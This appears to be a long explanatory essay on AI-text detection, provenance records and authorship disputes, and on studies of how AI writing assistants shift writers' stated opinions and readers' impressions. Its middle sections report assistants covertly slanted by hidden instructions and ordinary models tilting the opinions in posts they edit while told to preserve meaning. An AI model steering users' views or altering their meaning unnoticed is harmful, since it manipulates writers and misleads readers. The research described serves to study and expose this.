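An editor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that an AI wrote the text. That depends on the detector's error rates and on how common AI text is among the texts she checks. If *p* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate, then

P(AI | flag) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose someone uses a detector to check 10,000 texts, 5% of which are AI-written, and it catches 90% of those. It will correctly flag 450 of the 500 AI texts. With a false positive rate of 0.08%, it will also flag about eight of the 9,500 human texts, so 98% of its flags will be correct. With a rate of 1%, it will flag 95 human texts, and only 83% of its flags will be correct.

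| False positive rate | Human texts flagged, out of 9,500 | Correct flags if 5% of texts are AI | Correct flags if 1% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 8 | 98% | 92% |
| 1% | 95 | 83% | 48% |
| 2% | 190 | 70% | 31% |

The last row is roughly what Isley and colleagues found for Pangram 3.1 when "mixed" counted as a flag. The right-hand column shows why a detector that works well on marketing copy may do badly where AI use is rare. Even with a 1% false positive rate, more than half of the people it flagged there would be innocent.

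A pass from the detector also lowers the chance that a text is AI-written from 5% to about 0.5%, since only 50 of the roughly 9,540 texts it passed would be AI-written. A missing disclosure statement in a journal barely lowers that chance. The 0.5% figure holds only for text that an LLM worded, and only while the detector catches 90% of such text.

An editor can learn more by running a second detector of a different kind. On 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that the open Pangram model and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two such detectors will therefore seldom both flag the same human-written text. A second detector from the same developer is less useful, since the commercial and open Pangram models tend to miss the same AI texts.

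### MIT's advice against relying on detectors

In August 2026 a committee on AI in teaching at MIT (2026) recommended against relying on detectors. The committee said that some detectors are reasonably accurate on purely AI-generated text, but that they are unlikely to detect when a student has used AI for an outline or to edit a section. It warned of an arms race between students and software, and of detectors misjudging the work of non-native and neurodivergent writers. It added that even a low false positive rate makes students anxious and can seriously harm individuals. MIT's disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's output alone as sufficient evidence. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education*, a Boise State University committee rejected detector output as evidence of misconduct.

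Some of this is out of date. The MIT report elsewhere calls detection software "quite unreliable", which is true of many programs, but the best ones make very few errors on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. The committee is right about outlines, at least for detectors that judge wording. On editing, the results of Karr and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite problem, that detectors often flag AI polishing and can't distinguish it from ghostwriting.

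The argument about harm to individuals still holds with the better accuracy figures. A university that checked 100,000 honest assignments a year at a false positive rate of 0.08% would flag 80 of them. The flag wouldn't distinguish those students from the guilty, and a student can't refute a probability. The committee also cares whether teachers and students can trust each other when every essay goes through a detector, which accuracy doesn't address.

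It seems reasonable to use a good detector to estimate how much of a large body of text is AI-written, as researchers have done with newspapers, or to decide which texts deserve a closer look. Punishing someone only because a detector flagged their text is much harder to defend, although some online forums use detectors to enforce their rules. An author whose post is rejected loses far less than a student facing expulsion, so the same error rate may be tolerable for a forum but not for a school.

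### Records of the writing process

A writer under suspicion can try to show how the text was written. The simplest record is a folder of dated drafts. Word processors such as Google Docs keep a version history, which lets a reader see earlier versions of a document and their dates. Keystroke logs contain every key press, deletion and paste. Grammarly Authorship, for example, uses such data to report which parts of a document the writer typed and which she pasted.

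Version histories are most useful for casting doubt on a writer's claim. The MIT committee suggests that instructors have students work on a platform that stores versions and submit the history with the assignment. If the history shows that an essay that should take hours appeared within a few minutes, the instructor has reason to ask the student for an explanation.

A favourable record proves less. It shows that someone using the account entered these words in this order over this stretch of time, but not whether that person was copying them from a second screen. Composing tends to leave traces that copying doesn't, such as long pauses mid-sentence, abandoned openings and reordered paragraphs. But a reader has to interpret those traces, and people can fake a document's history. *AI Detection and Accountability* mentions a student who did this.

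A full draft from 2021 was almost certainly written by a person, because hardly anyone could have had an LLM write a presentable essay then. A draft from 2025 is weaker evidence, since an LLM could have written the draft too. Copies that other people hold are better evidence than copies on the writer's own computer, because she can't easily alter them later. A tutor's comments on an early chapter, or an email to a friend about a plot problem, are good evidence for the same reason.

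Honest writers may have none of this evidence. Someone who throws away her handwritten drafts, or saves each version over the last, can't produce it after somebody accuses her. Keystroke logs are also intrusive. The MIT committee complains that the software that locks students' computers during exams "feels like surveillance", and logging every deletion in an essay is open to the same complaint.

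An interview tests whether a writer understands her text and can defend it, which neither a detector nor a version history can show, and it requires no software. The committee recommends oral exams, and take-home work paired with a conversation in class. The bus driver's editor would learn more about whether she holds the views in her article by asking her whether she would accept taxis reserved for disabled passengers than by running the article through Pangram. But she might pass even if an LLM had drafted the article, as long as she had thought it through afterwards. Passing may be good enough for a newspaper, but not for an essay meant to show that a student can write.

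### Certificates and signatures

The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, introduced a mark called Human Authored in January 2025. An author registers a book with the Guild and signs an agreement attesting that a human wrote the text. She can then print the mark on the book, and the Guild lists the title in a public database. She can use AI to check spelling and grammar or help with research, but the "literary expression" has to be her own.

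The Guild takes the author's word and does not test the book. The agreement gives the mark its force, because someone who uses the mark falsely breaks a contract and misuses a trademark. This makes the claim in a byline explicit and makes lying riskier. A reader who sees the mark learns that the author was willing to take that risk.

The mark doesn't show that no AI influenced the book. It concerns wording, so a novelist who discussed her plot with a chatbot and then wrote every sentence herself could plausibly claim it. An author also can't always be sure that she qualifies, because an LLM asked only to fix her grammar may have made other changes.

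Unlike journals, which ask authors to disclose AI use, the Guild invites authors to declare that they didn't use it. Honest writers have good reason to accept, since the Guild's mark carries no stigma. Readers can infer very little from a missing mark as long as few human authors register. If most did, readers would suspect those who didn't, including some who just dislike the idea of certifying that they are human.

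The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, takes a more technical approach. It publishes a standard for attaching signed information to a file.

1. A camera, an editing program or a publisher records facts about a file, such as which tool created it, when, and whether AI generated any of it.
2. The software computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
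3. The signer uses a private cryptographic key to sign the facts and the hash together.
4. A reader's software uses the matching public certificate to check who signed, and recomputes the hash to see whether the content has changed since.

If both checks succeed, the reader knows that this signer vouched for these claims about this exact file, but not whether the claims are true. A newspaper could sign a statement that a columnist wrote her column unaided, and the signature would be valid even if she hadn't.

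C2PA suits photographs better than prose. A camera can sign a picture when it is taken, but no instrument can record a sentence as someone thinks of it. The nearest equivalent would be a word processor that signed its keystroke log. That would make the log very hard to alter later, but it couldn't show whether the writer was copying. PDF files can carry a signature, and recent versions of the standard can attach one to plain text as invisible characters, but retyping the text removes it. A text without C2PA data could therefore have been written by a person or an AI.

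Signatures are more useful for showing who is responsible for a text than who wrote it. If a reader finds a statement in a politician's name on an unfamiliar website, a valid signature from her office shows that the office issued it. She can't easily disown the statement, whether she, her staff or an LLM wrote it.

### A novel that nobody could authenticate

In July 2026 Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won a 14-way auction for a debut crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry. The two-book deal was worth more than $2 million, and People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026) gives 2028 as the planned year of publication. His agents withdrew the manuscript before the end of the month. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes their email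 to publishers, which says they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved".

Falade denies using AI. His agent, Marc Gerald, said Falade had given conflicting answers about AI after an editor raised concerns during the submission process, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Falade says the story, characters, structure and voice are his own, and that he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages to show how the book developed, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

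Drafts and messages are the right sort of evidence, especially messages, since their recipients would have copies. But publishing has no accepted way to weigh this evidence. No one has said how many drafts would be enough, and no body exists to examine them and decide whether an author has met the standard. It was enough for the agents that they could no longer vouch for the book, and they didn't need to conclude that an AI had written it.

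Mere doubt about whether a person wrote a book can be expensive for its publisher. American copyright law does not protect material that a machine generated without sufficient human authorship, so a publisher that pays $2 million for a novel may be unable to stop others from copying parts of it. Readers may also turn against the book. In March, Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after people online accused its author of using AI.

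A similar dispute followed in November. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose debut *Wild Horse Country* had already sold in several countries, denied using AI and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. In a letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reprinted on Substack, her agent acknowledged eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes. The agent also wrote that the agency's contract forbids AI use and that Mertens had said at the outset that she hadn't used it. The agent still saw "a significant question-mark" over the novel.

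Mertens had already given her word in a contract, much as authors do for the Human Authored mark. That didn't settle the matter, and there is little reason to think the mark would have. The detectors apparently didn't settle it either, since Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the book when two others had not. The other two may have missed something, as GPTZero missed many polished abstracts that Pangram caught, or Pangram may have been wrong. Even a correct flag wouldn't show whether an LLM had drafted a chapter or smoothed a few paragraphs.

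Established novelists can use their earlier work to defend a claim of authorship, but writers who have never published can't. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 recent stories without the authors' names. It named the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it said it knew well, and of none of the 91 by authors it didn't know. If an LLM or a human expert can recognise a novelist's style in a new manuscript, that is some evidence that she wrote it.

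Agents and publishers could tell new authors, before reading a manuscript, which uses of AI they allow, which records to keep, and who will examine those records if a question comes up. If a detector then flagged the manuscript, the author would have a fair chance of clearing herself in an inquiry. At present, authors learn what evidence they need only after somebody accuses them, when it is too late to collect it.

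## How AI assistance changes the views writers express and hold

A writer who can show every draft of her article may still express an opinion in it that she got from an AI. A writing tool can change her message by suggesting words while she writes, as email autocomplete does, or by revising a text she has finished. Suggestions come before she has decided what to say, so they can change what she thinks as well as what she writes. A revision may not change her opinion, but the text she signs may then express a different one.

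### Writing with a slanted assistant

In an early experiment on AI suggestions, run before ChatGPT's release, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post about whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like Reddit (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early LLM, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept suggestions one word at a time by pressing tab.

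In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other, that it is bad. One instruction at the top of the text wasn't enough, because GPT-3 followed the writer's opinion if she argued strongly for it. The researchers added a second instruction just before her latest sentence.

Independent judges labeled the opinion in each of 9,223 sentences. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Few participants had let GPT-3 write the post for them. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% of their sentences were suggestions accepted whole.

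In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, and shifted the opinions expressed in the posts by about 0.5. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but what people wrote seems to have changed more than what they believed.

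Most participants didn't notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and when it agreed with them, only 10% did.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, because people who have just stated an opinion tend to stick to it. They assigned the assistants at random, so the difference between the groups is still good evidence of an effect, but it can't show how much any one person's opinion changed.

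### Standardised tests, the death penalty and fracking

Several of the same researchers have since tested more political subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, putting their plans on record before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

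In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others got suggestions, each about 24 words long, from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote unaided. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the purpose of the study.

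In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative or liberal, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, which they had not done in the 2023 experiment.

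Participants rated their opinions from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". Those who had seen the slanted suggestions ended up, on average, almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who hadn't. A shift of that size could mean that nearly half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. In the second experiment, people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position, while unaided writers did not.

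Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect than seeing them as autocomplete suggestions, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. The list also came all at once, while the suggestions appeared mid-essay and continued whatever the person had typed. This makes it hard to say which feature of autocomplete matters, but it doesn't weaken the finding that autocomplete shifts people's views more than a list does.

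About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This group was self-selected, so comparing it with the unaided writers is less reliable than comparing the randomly assigned groups. But people who rejected every argument for testing probably included many who disliked it, which should have made a shift in its favour harder to find.

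The researchers expected a warning to help, as warnings do against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others straight after it. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who got no warning. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three-quarters of the people who wrote with the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. So a writer who assures an editor that the views in her article are her own may be sincere but mistaken.

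Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, work out what they think from what they wrote, or find that one side's arguments now come to mind more easily. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these. The failure of the warnings seems to fit the last explanation best, because telling people they have heard only one side doesn't give them the other side's arguments.

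### Judging suggestions instead of having ideas

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a similarly slanted assistant. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer watched a replay of the session with each participant, pausing it at key moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the participant had been thinking.

Most theories of writing hold that writers begin by searching their memory for something to say. The participants did start this way, recalling friends they had made in the pandemic or a wife who had lost friends over politics. But when they paused to plan the next sentence, the assistant suggested text. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Another said that thinking of a point took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree.

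An AI assistant can lead a writer to ask "Do I agree with this?" instead of "What do I think about this?" A writer has only a few answers of her own to the second question and has to find them herself, but she could agree with a great many of the views an assistant might suggest. A participant who had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". They probably weren't, but the essay was no longer the one the participant had planned.

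Writers adapted the suggestions they accepted. Some changed "however" to "but" or shortened a sentence, and one deleted "overall" from a claim that social media is, overall, good for society. Many added an example from their own lives. Suppose the bus driver accepts the suggested concession about disabled passengers, then adds a story about a man in a wheelchair who often rides her route. Her readers will assume that the man made her think of the concession, when the concession made her think of him.

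Suggestions influenced writers even when they rejected them. Two participants disliked the assistant's opinions and argued against them, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about. One began typing faster so that suggestions wouldn't have time to appear. Two others came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted sentences without reading them to the end. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

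Bhat and colleagues sorted the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by topic and looked for the same pattern. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about connecting with the world. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person wrote about it by 3.97, or by 1.65 when counting only words that people typed themselves. If 20% of people would have written about a topic anyway, those figures mean that about 50% and 29% would do so after seeing a suggestion.

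The odds probably overstate the assistant's influence because it continues whatever the person is typing, so someone already writing about cyberbullying is likely to see a suggestion about it. The differences between the groups aren't inflated in this way, since people didn't choose their assistant.

Writers who used the AI took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than unaided writers, apparently because they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions.

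Bhat and colleagues propose that designers show inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, and use a sidebar for ideas that might change her argument. Naaman's simpler habit is to write down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for anything. Then, he told Science News, "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine." This should protect a writer from adopting an AI's ideas as she composes, but she may still hand her finished draft to an LLM for editing.

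### Revising a finished draft

Abdulhai and colleagues, whose grammar edit reversed a student's argument about self-driving cars, studied both people writing with an LLM and LLMs revising finished essays. In the first study, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and a randomly chosen group could use GPT-4o mini. The 27 who used it extensively wrote essays that took no side 68.9% more often than the unaided writers did, according to an LLM that classified the essays. Compared with the unaided writers, they felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

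This doesn't show that GPT-4o mini changed anybody's mind about money. The 27 heavy users chose to rely on it, and people with no firm opinion may be the most likely to let an LLM write their essay. The people who used it only for information or advice, or to write a minor part, wrote essays much like those of the unaided writers, which fits either explanation. The difference in the writing is clearer. The heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. So when an LLM writes for them, people seem to leave out their first-hand experience, which most needs someone to vouch for it.

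The second study avoids the problem of self-selection, because the essays already existed. The students who wrote about self-driving cars in 2021 had also revised their drafts themselves after reading the expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues compared those revisions with the ones by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and measured change in several ways:

- **Meaning.** An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. The distance between a draft and its revision shows how much changed. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The LLMs moved them further, all in much the same direction, into a region where no student's essay lay.
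- **Vocabulary.** The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs in two texts, and is zero if the frequencies are identical. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.
- **Grammar and tone.** In general revisions the LLMs used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts. They also used more positive and more negative words. The students changed any of these categories by only a few per cent.

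None of these measures counts changed conclusions. Embeddings respond to style as well as content, so an essay's embedding can change a lot while its argument stays the same. Abdulhai and colleagues say that LLMs often changed a writer's conclusion and give examples, but they don't report how many of the 86 essays this happened in.

The claim that LLMs distort a text even when asked for light edits also needs qualifying, because the instructions differed more than their labels suggest. These are the shifts in meaning for GPT-5 mini when it saw only the draft, without the expert's comments:

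| Label | What the instruction said | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar" | 0.051 |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count" | 0.240 |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth | 0.361 |

The "minimal" results are weak evidence about light editing because the LLM was told to rewrite the essay. A request for grammar fixes produced about a fifth of the shift seen in those results. Adding the expert's comments to the grammar request roughly tripled its shift (from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini), as measured by a second embedding model with a different scale. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request for grammar fixes.

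If the bus driver asks only for grammar fixes, her article will probably change much less than the headline finding suggests. If she types "improve this", the change will probably be closer to the larger shifts. But a small average shift doesn't guarantee that her argument is unchanged, because an edit can reverse a sentence's meaning by changing very few words.

### Ordinary tools and slant

As far as users know, no commercial assistant is slanted as heavily as the ones in these experiments. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out what such a tool could do, and Bhat and colleagues accept that their version may exaggerate the problem. GPT-3 also tends to follow a writer's opinion, which suggests that an ordinary autocomplete would often strengthen the view she already has. None of these experiments measured people's attitudes to a topic after they had written about it with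 an unmodified assistant.

The evidence is better on what unmodified models do to a text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine LLMs from five families draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics, from gun control to nuclear energy. The instructions were to preserve the voice and meaning of the human text. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis left out edits that switched sides, since users would probably notice them and not post them.

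The models still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts. Google's Gemma 3 made posts about atheism less favourable and posts on every other topic in the main test more favourable. The other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, showed broadly similar patterns, though on a few topics the shift was too small to be sure of. In an example the researchers made up, a user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, and the improved post urges everyone to embrace it.

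The topics in the main test included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the tilt may come from a tendency to make everything sound more enthusiastic, not from a political leaning. Users also can't easily predict the direction of the tilt by asking a model for its opinion. The opinions models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with the tilt in their edits (0.41), and on atheism the two went in opposite directions.

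A small tilt could matter if it affects many people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model a network whose members repeatedly update their opinions. Each person gives weight *s* to her original view and the rest to the opinions she reads in other people's posts. An LLM edits every post, keeping a share *m* of the opinion in it and replacing the rest with a fixed opinion of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence in the network is balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of one round of editing, multiplied by

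(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, the LLM's is 0.70, and *m*, the weight an edited post keeps on its writer's opinion, is 0.9. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.03. If people give their original view a weight of 0.3, the average opinion eventually moves about 1.9 times as far as that, to about 0.46, because readers shift toward the edited posts, write slightly shifted posts themselves, and the LLM shifts those again. If people give their original view a weight of 0.6, the average opinion moves only about 0.6 times as far as the posts did in that first round.

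In simulations on real social networks, with an editing tilt estimated from Gemma's edits, opinions eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of one round. This result depends on the assumption that people move towards whatever opinions they read, and nobody has observed such amplification in a real network. LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts for more than two years but has since withdrawn the feature.

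A company could also build in a slant, deliberately or without much thought. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts to readers. Given 78 posts about abortion, half on each side, Grok's explanations supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones. Most of the difference came from one instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. Although this feature is for readers, a company could just as easily give a writing assistant a similar instruction.

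### Hurry, pay and the passage of time

The participants also had little reason to care what they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task of about six minutes. People who finished their posts quickly were more affected. On a scale from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), the assistant moved posts by 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. So haste explains only part of the effect. The bus driver is writing about her own job under her own name, so she has more reason to take her time.

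Having more at stake doesn't always make people careful. Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, taking one human-written and one LLM-generated review of each paper, as classified by Pangram. The conference prohibited reviewers from generating reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see their names. The LLM-generated reviews were still more than twice as likely to raise reproducibility, while human reviewers commented more on clarity and relevance. The LLM-generated reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 for the human reviews. (The study's abstract calls this a full point, but it is 0.3.) Reviewers who use an LLM to write their reviews may differ from those who don't, so the LLM may not explain the whole gap, but two reviews of the same paper should not differ so consistently.

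Writers can correct an LLM's text before they publish it, but most seem not to. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people who were asked to edit an AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion changed it only 23% of the time.

The biggest unknown is how long a shift in attitude lasts. Both teams that tested autocomplete asked for people's opinions shortly after they finished writing and did not follow up. The closest evidence comes from conversations with chatbots. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgement were still there after about two weeks, but in only 47 people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for five to ten months. In two of its studies, the AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately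 after the conversation, and 1.9 points of that shift remained at the follow-up.

If shifts from autocomplete faded at that rate, a half-point shift on a five-point scale would shrink to about 0.07 points. They might fade more slowly. Bhat and colleagues cite research showing that people are more influenced by arguments they develop themselves than by ones they hear from others, and the writers they interviewed developed the AI's arguments with their own stories. People may also use an autocomplete tool every day, whereas the participants in these experiments used one once.

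Even if the bus driver's attitude returns to what it was within a few months, her published article will still contain the concession she accepted from the assistant, and anyone who looks up her views on driverless taxis will find it.

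## What readers wrongly infer about writers who use AI

Someone who looks up the bus driver's views will also form an impression of how sure she is, how much she knows and perhaps whether she went to university. Readers routinely guess such things from wording. If an LLM chose the wording, some of their guesses will reflect the LLM's habits rather than anything about her.

*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that measured how much AI assistance changes what readers believe about a writer. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

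### One writer, two paragraphs

For the main experiment, in the summer of 2025, the team recruited 1,501 adults in the UK, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three political propositions from a pool of 100, for example that COVID-19 vaccination should be compulsory. For each proposition, a writer went through these steps:

1. She rated her agreement from 0 to 100.
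2. She listed at least two reasons as bullet points.
3. She wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek wrote another paragraph from just one of these (the rating, the bullet points or her paragraph).
5. She edited the AI's paragraph until she felt that it reflected her opinion.
6. She chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her opinion to someone.

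Another 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each and rated them on 29 attributes of the opinion, the writing and the writer. Nobody told them that AI might be involved. Each writer wrote one paragraph and edited the other, so differences between writers can't explain a difference in the ratings. The researchers call a systematic difference in the ratings a distortion. They left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph, because she would presumably not have sent the AI's.

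All 29 attributes shifted. These are some of the changes on scales from 0 to 100:

| How the text or its writer seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | about +10 |
| Clear | about +9 |
| Relevant to the issue | about +8 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | about +5 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | about −1 |
| Angry | about −3 |

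Writers who used AI seemed to hold stronger opinions and to express them more pleasantly. The 4.5-point increase in apparent extremity is small for any one writer, but all three AI models had this effect. Someone who judges public opinion from comment pages full of AI-assisted text would therefore think people disagree more sharply than they do.

Readers also guessed differently about writers' backgrounds when the writers used AI. The odds that a reader placed the writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high. If 30% of readers would guess from the bus driver's own paragraph that she has a degree, multiplying the odds by five would raise that to about 68%. The odds that readers guessed a higher income bracket were more than four times as high, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. Readers were also slightly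 more likely to think the writer was white.

The distortion was smaller when the writer gave the AI more material. Averaged over the 20 attributes rated from 0 to 100, the shift was about 10 points when the AI saw only a rating or bullet points. It was about 6 points when the AI was told to "improve" the writer's full paragraph, and between 4 and 5 when it was told to "rewrite" it. So the bus driver would roughly halve the distortion by writing a full draft first, but she wouldn't eliminate it.

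### Writers who look alike

AI also made the writers harder to tell apart. On 22 of the 29 attributes, readers' ratings varied significantly less for AI-assisted paragraphs than for unaided ones. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

Making hesitant and certain writers sound alike may be a worse problem than raising average apparent confidence. If AI added 7.8 points to everyone's apparent confidence, a reader who knew that could subtract 7.8 and be right on average. But if a hesitant writer and a certain one end up with much the same paragraph, no correction will let her tell them apart.

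In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested whether readers can recover such differences, using AI models as the readers. They had four open models polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility and politeness. A classifier then ranked the messages by hostility after Llama 3.1 8B, the model that rewrote most heavily, had polished those of a random half of the senders. Among senders who belonged in the most hostile tenth, the classifier placed 73% of those who wrote unaided in that tenth, but only 6% of those whose messages had been polished.

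Retraining the classifier on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost information about hostility. When Chen and Chen had an LLM act as the reader, told it that an AI had polished the message, and asked it to judge the original writer, the LLM recovered only 6%.

Qwen3-14B, a lighter editor, did much less damage, changing about 10% of the words and preserving 94% of the information about hostility. Human readers might also notice things that the models missed. Still, the result fits the drop in perceived anger in the British experiment. After editing, a furious complaint to the council and a mildly irritated one may sound equally courteous, so the official who reads them can't tell which resident is angrier.

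### "I reviewed it and it reflects my view"

Every AI-assisted paragraph in the British comparison went through human review, but writers edited only 23% of them. Half of those edited paragraphs stayed at least 96% the same as the AI's version.

They also liked the AI paragraphs they approved. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written a paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort. When Röttger and colleagues asked them why they preferred the AI's paragraph, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

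Such a writer could honestly sign a statement that she reviewed the text and that it reflects her view, much like the one journals ask authors to print. Readers would learn that she found nothing to disagree with, but not whether she is as certain, well informed or unwilling to change her mind as she seems to them. She can check a paragraph for statements she rejects fairly easily, but judging how it makes her look to a stranger is much harder because she already knows what she thinks and how strongly.

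Review works better on mistakes of fact. Clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in medical notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of research on such tools. Omissions were harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. A writer can miss a "perhaps" that an LLM has deleted for the same reason.

People also edit more when someone depends on the text. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* studied 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting who could start from an AI draft when answering patients. They did so for 58% of 919 replies, but kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. In one example, the draft told a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician's reply advised four weeks,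 explained what would happen if the result was high, and began with some sympathy. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other live trials also used AI drafts little and nearly always edited them.

Those clinicians knew things that the AI didn't, and a patient would act on their answer. The British writers were paid volunteers whose paragraphs weren't going to be used, so people probably edit a text that matters to them more than 23% of the time.

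However, higher stakes don't guarantee that people will check AI text in particular more closely. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, paid people with relevant expertise to edit research abstracts so that expert reviewers would accept them. When the editors didn't know where an abstract came from, they changed the AI-written ones less than the human-written ones, often because they found them more readable. When they knew the source, the difference disappeared, mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. Knowing that an AI had written an abstract hardly changed how much they edited it.

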